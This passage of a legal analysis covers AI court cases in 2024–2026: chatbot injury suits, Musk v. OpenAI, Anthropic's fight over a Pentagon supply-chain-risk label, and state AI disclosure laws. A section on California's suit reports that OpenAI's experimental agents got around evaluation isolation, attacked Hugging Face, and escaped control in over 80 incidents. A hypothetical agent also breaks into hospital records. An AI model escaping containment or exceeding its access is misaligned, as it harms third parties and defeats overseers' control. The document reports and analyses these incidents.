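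The widow can draw some support from *Garcia* on duty. Conway held that under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it must take precautions. She found that Garcia had alleged enough to support such a duty in the release of Character.AI. But Garcia's complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew about the specific danger to users like her son. In the shooting case, another person's crime came between the chatbot and the victims, which usually makes it harder to show that a company should have foreseen the harm.

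The argument that developers speak through their chatbots may also be awkward for OpenAI. CDT and EFF cited OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, as evidence that developers make editorial choices. Their example was the rule against giving detailed steps for activities that could harm people. A plaintiff could cite the same rule to show that OpenAI foresaw that someone might ask ChatGPT for help with violence.

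Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, has brought a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Florida has also sued OpenAI, under consumer protection law. A federal judge sent that case back to state court in September 2026, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

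Any appeal in the federal shooting cases would go to the Eleventh Circuit, the court that FIRE and the other groups wanted to hear *Garcia*. Any appeal in the California suicide case would go through the state's appeals courts. The two court systems could disagree about whether a chatbot's words are speech, and only the US Supreme Court could settle the question for both.

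## Briefs on who controls AI companies and their models, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers in the copyright and chatbot cases rarely had reason to discuss who should control powerful AI. Amici raised that question in *Musk v. OpenAI*, which concerned whether a charity would keep control of the company, and in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, which concerned whether a developer may limit what the military does with its model. The judges let most of the amici file but decided the cases on narrower grounds.

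### Encode and the former OpenAI employees

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a for-profit arm that could take money from investors, and the nonprofit kept control of it. By late 2024 the company planned to end that control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a rival AI company, had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland for a preliminary injunction, which would block the change until trial.

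Encode filed a brief supporting the injunction. It argued that if OpenAI might build AI that transforms society, the public has a strong interest in a charity controlling that technology, because a charity must put its mission ahead of investors' returns. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building such AI first, and Encode doubted that a for-profit business would keep that promise.

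The judge accepted briefs from Encode and from Delaware's attorney general, who oversees charities incorporated in the state and was already reviewing the plan. Encode's argument was relevant because a judge considering an injunction has to weigh the public interest. In March 2025 the judge refused the injunction but offered an early trial on the main claims, partly because of the public interest at stake. Musk's lawyers had also stressed the public interest, so Encode can't take much credit for the offer.

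Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file their own brief on April 11, 2025, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). They argued that OpenAI would "fundamentally violate its mission" if the nonprofit gave up control, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*. They also offered first-hand evidence, saying that the mission had drawn them to the company and, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, that Altman had misled them. One called Altman a "person of low integrity", according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025).

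The judge refused the brief in her order on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, writing that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues. On a motion to dismiss, as in *Garcia*, the judge asks only whether the law offers a remedy for what the plaintiff alleges, so it did not matter that few outsiders knew more about OpenAI than the people who filed the brief.

Suppose one of the twelve had heard Altman tell a staff meeting that nonprofit control would never end. If Musk's complaint already alleged such a promise, the judge had to assume it was true, so the employee's account added nothing. If the complaint didn't allege one, the judge could not add it for Musk. In either case, the account could not help her decide whether a donor may sue to enforce a charity's promises. No one had cross-examined the twelve, and their recollections belonged in a trial, where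 they could testify as the sports officials did in the Betamax case.

They might also have done better by filing in December, when the judge was considering the public interest. By April she had refused the injunction.

Less than two weeks after the request, several of the former employees joined the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring, Fortune reported. Unlike the judge, those officials could investigate the facts and negotiate terms, so they had the power to act on what the employees knew. The letter was only one of many pressures on OpenAI, which said in May that the nonprofit would stay in control and mentioned its discussions with both offices. The company completed a revised restructuring in October 2025.

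Musk's suit went to trial in spring 2026. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission.

### A supplier that set limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which was mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were contractual only, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and did not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

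In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

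Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 under two statutes, so the company had to bring two cases. It challenged one designation before Judge Rita Lin in the federal district court in San Francisco. The other was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

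The Pentagon had serious reasons for wanting a different supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who worried that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael feared that the company might disable its software.

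This argument is stronger when applied to updates. Even if the Pentagon runs a copy of Claude that Anthropic cannot reach, in three months it will need a newer version, which Anthropic will have trained. If that version refuses a lawful task, the Pentagon may find out only when it tries the task. Judge Gregory Katsas pressed Anthropic's lawyer on this at the May hearing, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

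Judge Lin answered that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. These facts are good evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, but a weaker answer to the complaint that an army should not depend on a supplier that forbids some lawful operations. Nobody disputed, however, that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The cases were about whether it could also label the company a security risk and keep its contractors from using Claude in military work.

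### Fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one for the government

On March 11, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to stay the designation while the case proceeded. Twelve groups each filed a brief supporting the company over the next six days, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court entered the first brief 83 minutes after Anthropic's motion, so its signers must have prepared it in advance. All twelve groups filed again in April, when the court considered the merits, as did three new groups.

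| Kind of filer | For the stay, March 2026 | Added on the merits, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade groups | TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, CCIA and the Information Technology Industry Council (one brief); ACT, which represents app developers | |
| Civil liberties groups and allies | FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association (one brief); the ACLU and CDT (one brief) | |
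| Former officials and judges | Former service secretaries and retired senior officers; former senior national security officials; 149 former judges with the Democracy Defenders Fund | Former CIA director Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology |
| Rival companies' staff | Employees of OpenAI and Google | |
| Businesses and investors | Freedom Economy Business Association, Omidyar Network and others | |
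| Policy groups and scholars | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Progress and others; the law professor Alan Rozenshtein | Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation |
| Religious filers | Catholic moral theologians and ethicists | Faith Family Technology Network |

Most of the trade groups' arguments were about government contracts. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the four groups warned that if an agency can turn a disagreement over contract terms into a security designation, companies will reconsider selling to the government. Their members had built Claude into products for the military and did not know what they had to remove. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department had already said in the California case that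 the designation at issue there still allowed contractors to use Claude for other customers, and even as a tool for writing military software.

The D.C. Circuit requires an amicus to certify that a separate brief is necessary. TechNet's lawyers certified that no other amicus could offer the technology sector's perspective, although ACT, another technology trade group, had filed in March. CCIA's interest also went beyond solidarity with a competitor, since its members Google and Amazon are large investors in Anthropic.

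The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* accepted that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply chain risks. It argued that the 2018 law defines those risks in technical, operational terms, and that under the law, reducing the risks is preferable to banning a supplier. One of its signers, Dean Ball, had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

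Employees of rival companies came closest to making a safety argument. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told Judge Lin that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons pose real dangers. They argued that the limits developers set are an important safeguard until Congress regulates these uses. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies. Microsoft also filed a brief in California. Two groups from the D.C. case filed there in June, at the summary judgment stage: the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) and the coalition led by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026).

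The government's only amicus in the D.C. Circuit was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology makes operations uncertain. The count of 15 to one is weak evidence of how strong that argument is, because the government was a party with its own expert lawyers and did not need trade groups to describe the military's interests.

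The court also turned away two would-be amici. One was an individual with a one-page brief, and the other, the Human Flag Association, filed after the hearing.

### Two courts, two answers

In California, Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit a week later. The order, which *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces, quotes an amicus brief that called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder". Lin would not go that far, but she found that the measures could cripple the company. She based that finding on evidence from the parties, not on the brief.

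On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute before her. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

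The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. In its April 8 order, it admitted all twelve briefs but refused the stay, without deciding who was likely to win. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable financial harm, but gave more weight to the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Much of the disagreement was about the word "manipulate." The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in its ordinary sense of skilfully controlling something, which requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought the surrounding words limited it to subversive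 acts carried out by deception.

A supplier that secretly adds code to disable a military radio would be a supply chain risk on either reading, but only the majority's reading also covers a supplier that openly trains its software to refuse certain tasks. Henderson's reading fits the neighbouring words better and does not treat an openly stated contract term as sabotage. The majority's reading takes more account of the military's problem, because a system that refuses a task during an operation is equally useless whatever its maker intended.

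The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin had found the opposite, though she was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower statute in her case.

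Neither D.C. Circuit opinion is known to have relied on an amicus brief. Bot Mutiny's detailed summary of both opinions mentions none. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) traces the narrow reading of the law to Anthropic's own stay motion, although CCIA was an amicus and had reason to publicize any influence it had. Henderson did warn that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label, much as the trade groups had predicted. But Anthropic had good reason to make that point itself, and Henderson had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

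On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Panetta, the former national security officials and the Catholic theologians filed in support, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. These supporters may matter more now than they did before the panel, because the full court has to judge whether the case is important enough to rehear. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive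 branch.

### What outsiders could say about safety

Whether a judge would listen to a safety argument depended less on who made it than on what the judge had to decide. Encode and the former employees both thought OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control, but Encode filed when the legal test included the public interest, and the employees filed when it didn't. The D.C. Circuit also had to consider the public interest when Anthropic asked for a stay, and it accepted all twelve briefs filed in March. Both courts heard arguments about the public interest but refused the relief these amici wanted.

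Safety mattered even less once the D.C. Circuit and Judge Lin reached the merits, and neither had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Judge Lin in California treated Amodei's warnings about autonomous weapons as speech that the government may not punish, whether or not he was right. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that this was irrelevant.

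In April, the D.C. Circuit ordered the parties to explain whether, and how, Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivering them, a question engineers could have helped answer. Amici had two weeks to address it in their briefs. The employees of OpenAI and Google were probably the amici best able to answer, but the brief they filed on April 22 was 3,282 words long, the same length as their March brief, so they had probably changed little or nothing. The majority concluded that Anthropic reshapes Claude whenever it trains a new version, and this became one of its main reasons for ruling against the company. A brief explaining how far a customer can test a new version before relying on it might have helped the judges more than another statement of support.

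## Whether courts or legislatures will set AI safety rules

In the rulings described so far, no court has specified how a developer should make a model safer. Courts could still make such rules in three ways. In an injury suit, they decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken, which lawyers call the standard of care. When someone challenges a safety statute, courts uphold it or strike it down. They also decide whether federal law displaces a state's rule, which is called preemption. Only an injury suit can produce a rule before any legislature has acted.

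### A duty to test, made two ways

Suppose an AI agent that manages computer networks breaks into a hospital's records while finishing a task for another customer. The hospital sues the developer for negligence, arguing that the developer should have tested how the agent behaves when something blocks it. The judge decides whether the developer owed the hospital a duty of care, a question that also came up in *Garcia*. A jury then decides whether skipping the test was careless.

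American lawyers often explain that decision with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A precaution is necessary if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the test costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.4%, it prevents an expected loss of $3 million, so a careful developer would run it. If the test cost $4 million, a developer could reasonably skip it. Nobody knows these probabilities for a new model, so each side would hire experts to estimate them. The developer couldn't avoid liability merely by showing that its competitors skip the test. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios, although most other tugs lacked them too.

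A verdict for the hospital would still leave the rule vague. The jury would find that this developer was careless, without saying which tests would have been enough, and the next jury could disagree.

A legislature can be more specific than a court. It can list the dangers a developer must test for, or tell an agency to choose the tests and update them. If the law also requires the developer to publish the results, it compels speech as well as regulating conduct, so the developer can invoke the First Amendment. Against a state law, the developer can also argue that federal law preempts the rule or that the rule burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

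| | Negligence suit | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | After someone suffers harm | Before release |
| Who can challenge it | The losing party, on appeal | Any company the law covers, or its trade group, often before the law takes effect |
| Where amici can enter | When the judge considers the duty of care, and on appeal | When a challenger asks for an injunction, and on appeal |
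| Whom it binds | The parties, unless an appeals court sets a precedent | Every developer the law covers |

Courts and legislatures can work together. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as proof of it, so a testing law would give the hospital's lawyers something to cite. Passing the required tests usually helps a developer but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

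### Trade groups and free speech groups against state laws

Besides filing briefs, a trade group can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone, the subject fits the group's purpose, and the case doesn't need each member to take part. As a plaintiff, it chooses the court, calls witnesses and can appeal. NetChoice often sues this way. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) mentions NetChoice's suits over child safety laws in California, Utah and Mississippi, and over the Florida and Texas laws in *Moody*. All of these laws concern social media and other online services, not AI models.

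NetChoice's California suit could still matter a great deal for AI. The state had required online businesses to report on the risks their products pose to children and how they address those risks. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), the Ninth Circuit blocked the law because the reports required businesses "to opine on" the risk of harmful content. A law that makes AI developers publish an assessment of their models' dangers looks similar. The suit therefore helped create a precedent against safety reporting, while no one can show that NetChoice's amicus briefs in the AI cases have had as much effect.

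FIRE's lawyers represented NetChoice against that law, and FIRE also files as an amicus against state laws on AI. In *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, a satire site challenged California's AB 2655, which requires large platforms to remove deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 120 days before an election. The trial judge held that Section 230 preempts the law, and California appealed to the Ninth Circuit. FIRE and the think tank TechFreedom filed as amici in support of the site in March 2026.

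California argued that its law does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no choice about what to remove. FIRE replied that removing content is the essence of publishing, and that a state can't avoid Section 230 by taking the decision away from the platform. This seems right, since otherwise the strictest removal laws would be the safest from challenge. But Section 230 covers content that other people supply, so this argument would be much less useful against a law that makes a developer test its own model.

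FIRE's other argument is more dangerous for AI safety laws. FIRE told the court that a state restricting political speech must show evidence of an existing problem, and that nobody has shown that deepfakes meaningfully affected American elections. It also objected that the law could cover a neighbour's post about a candidate's property line, or a fake video in which a candidate speaks words they actually wrote. Many AI safety laws aim to prevent disasters that have not happened yet, so a judge who demanded the same kind of evidence would find little. But courts require it only under their strictest test, so the danger depends largely on whether they see a safety law as a restriction on speech.

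### xAI and the Justice Department

During 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI was fighting AI laws in three states.

| State law | What it requires | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2013 | Developers must publish a summary of their training data | The trial judge refused to block it in March 2026, and xAI appealed |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Developers of "high-risk" systems must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Colorado repealed it and passed a replacement |
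| Minnesota, HF 1606 | Websites and apps must not let users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people | The trial judge refused to block it in September 2026, but the Eighth Circuit did so in October |

The Justice Department took part in the Colorado and Minnesota cases. In July 2025, Congress had rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that President Trump signed an executive order that December creating a task force in the department solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The administration was asking judges for part of what Congress had refused to enact. An executive order alone can't normally override a state law, so the department has to rely on a federal statute or the Constitution.

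In April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit over Colorado's AI bias law as a party, its first such move against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). xAI claimed that the law violated the First Amendment, interfered with interstate trade, and denied due process and equal protection (PPC Land, *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, 2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the law by July. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, although *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended. The suit may have hastened the repeal, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

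In Minnesota, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest that took no side on the injunction but argued that the state's ban goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The trial judge still refused the injunction. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown irreparable harm, and he did not discuss whether the company was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Whether the department's filing influenced that decision is unknown.

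### Which test a disclosure law must pass

The California case matters most for safety rules, because it may settle how hard it is to defend a law that makes AI developers publish information. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
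- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It covers disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they reasonably relate to the state's interest and aren't too burdensome.

Judge Jesus Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, since it helps people compare products. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and found it too early to say whether the law demanded too much. But he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

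How a testing law fares in court could depend on its wording. If the law required a developer to list its tests and scores, a court might well treat the disclosure as factual. But a developer required to explain how dangerous its model is could argue that the state was forcing it to give an opinion on a disputed subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid judgments. That is sound legal advice, but a regulator worried about catastrophe probably wants the developer's judgment more than the scores.

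Safety groups, largely absent from the copyright cases, have filed in this one. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, led a coalition of 29 organizations and individuals supporting California. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label and asks for the *Zauderer* test, which would protect disclosure laws better than Bernal's ruling did. LASST argues that the burden is light, citing the reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI itself already publish on their models. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, also wants the appeals court to affirm Bernal on the First Amendment claim. The institute says in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have "substantial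 leeway" to pass such laws.

*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) explains why LASST's lawyers filed. They fear that a win for xAI would become a "roadmap" for attacking the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, and any disclosure rule Congress might pass. They may overstate the reach of one ruling, because those laws require different information. Still, the Ninth Circuit's choice of test would bind every federal trial court in California, whichever side wins.

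### Florida and California sue OpenAI

A state can also ask a court to impose safety measures under existing general laws. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman, claiming that they knowingly released an unsafe product and ignored warnings (giga.law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Cites 'Litany of Harms' Caused by ChatGPT*). Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows lawmakers which problems they might regulate, even if Florida loses.

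California's suit, filed on November 16, 2026, is about how OpenAI tests its models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint centres on a July incident in which about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that experimental models in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls isolating them from the internet. The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares.

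The nuisance claim could lead to something close to a testing rule. If California wins, the judge can order OpenAI to end the nuisance and might require isolated test systems and constant monitoring. The order would bind only OpenAI, which says it is already adding such safeguards, but other developers would probably read it carefully.

The penalties are harder to predict. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. Eighty violations by each defendant would cost $400,000 in total, which would hardly deter a large company. But if the court found that both defendants had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $5 billion.

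Amici will probably get their first chance if OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss the case. The technology trade groups have a reason to file, because a nuisance theory that works against OpenAI could work against their other members.

### Three bills in Congress

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills in Congress got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

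*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were pending on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.
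- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. By contrast, in June Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). If Congress passed one of the December bills, developers would find it harder to argue that federal law displaces a stricter state testing rule. They could still bring First Amendment claims, including against the federal law.

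The three bills are far from certain to pass. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats, who lead all three bills, will control the next Congress, but the president can veto what it passes. In the meantime, the executive branch is making its own rules, which are the most immediate federal demands on developers. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also say that requiring approval before release would, in effect, turn the administration's current practice into law.

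### The argument for leaving it to legislatures

In the Betamax case, Justice Stevens deferred to Congress because it can weigh all the interests that a new technology affects. The similar argument for having legislatures set AI safety rules is that they can gather better information than judges can, write one rule for everyone in advance, and answer to voters.

Legislators can hear from anyone and commission research, while a judge mostly sees what the two sides present. But what legislators learn about AI goes out of date quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, and a list of tests written today might be obsolete by then. Legislators can avoid this by letting a regulator choose the tests, though the regulator's expertise then matters more than theirs. Hearings also don't always uncover what a company knows. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its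 80 or more incidents, according to the California complaint, and the larger number came out when a state with subpoena power investigated. Congress can also choose to issue subpoenas.

Legislatures have a bigger advantage in being able to act before anyone gets hurt, but they often don't use it. Whitmer and Rashkovich note that Congress passed the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act only after an untested drug solvent had killed more than 100 people. It waited for the thalidomide disaster before making drug companies prove that their products were safe and effective. The new state laws on advanced AI are more encouraging, since no comparable disaster preceded them.

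If House members never have to vote on an AI bill, voters have no record by which to hold them accountable. Money may also matter. Irwin, one of Hashim's co-authors, expects AI campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed what the industry and its critics spent in the 2026 midterms. But money hasn't decided everything so far, since the bills in Congress became stricter during 2026 despite the lobbying.

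Another argument is that Congress can correct a court that misreads a statute. Legal scholars including Richard Hasen in 2013 and Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge in 2014 counted these overrides and found that they had become much rarer by the early 2000s. The technology cases fit that pattern. Congress replaced the piano roll ruling within about a year but never reversed the Betamax ruling, and it added a sex trafficking exception to Section 230 about 20 years after passing the law. Counting overrides can't show how often Congress left a ruling alone because it agreed with it, but the counts do suggest that Congress often can't be relied on to correct a bad ruling.

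Congress also can't override a constitutional ruling by passing an ordinary statute. It could pass a law to correct Judge Stein if he misreads fair use in the OpenAI case, but if the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment forbids mandatory safety reports, neither Congress nor any state could restore the requirement by passing another law. Judges therefore have more reason to be cautious in the disclosure cases than in the copyright cases.

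### The argument for courts

A court must decide a valid claim, even if the question is unpopular or the defendant is powerful, whereas a legislature can leave a bill in committee. Each side in a case can cross-examine the other's witnesses, so a court may test a developer's safety claims more thoroughly than a legislative hearing would. Courts can also develop the rules case by case as the technology changes.

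AI cases often end without resolving the main legal question. *Bartz* and *Garcia* settled before an appeals court ruled, and the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* on other grounds. A developer that expects to lose can settle to avoid a precedent. Courts are also slow. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and got its appeal ruling in 2026, more than five years after the product left the market.

Liability also works worst for the largest risks, because damages encourage care only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and a $500 million test would remove that risk. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the test is worth far more to society than it costs. But the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to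 run the test.

A statute can require a safety test and penalize companies that skip it, even if nothing goes wrong. For catastrophic risks, this is a stronger argument for legislation than any claim that legislators know more than judges. Courts are a much better fit for smaller and more frequent harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable teenager, because companies can afford the damages and each case adds evidence.

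### What each coalition asks for

Technology trade groups ask judges to show restraint in copyright cases but to intervene against state statutes. In *Mosaic*, CCIA (2026) and its partners argued that fair use exists to promote progress, "Not Protectionism", and asked the judge to reject the market dilution theory. NetChoice and CCIA also sue states directly. Their allies mostly ask governments for fewer rules. AI Progress asked the White House to oppose compulsory licences and mandatory disclosure of training data, and Chamber of Progress warns state lawmakers not to drive innovation away.

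These positions can be consistent, because Congress may rewrite federal copyright law, while no state may violate the Constitution. But an industry risks little by saying that Congress should decide when Congress rarely does. The December bills are a better test of the principle, because they would add federal rules without removing the stricter state ones.

Safety groups want legislatures to write rules and judges to uphold them. Roll Call reported that one safety group criticized the June draft in Congress for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LASST is defending a state law in court. But these groups don't always want judges to wait for legislators. Encode asked Judge Conway to let *Garcia* proceed even though no statute dealt specifically with chatbots like Character.AI.

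Rights holders want judges to rule now that training infringes copyright, and they lobby policymakers for licensing. Some have also joined safety groups in LASST's coalition, which includes entertainment industry trade associations (LASST). AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes copyrighted work, which helps a record company decide whom to sue and helps a safety researcher understand a model. A record company would have much less reason to support a law on testing models for dangerous behaviour.
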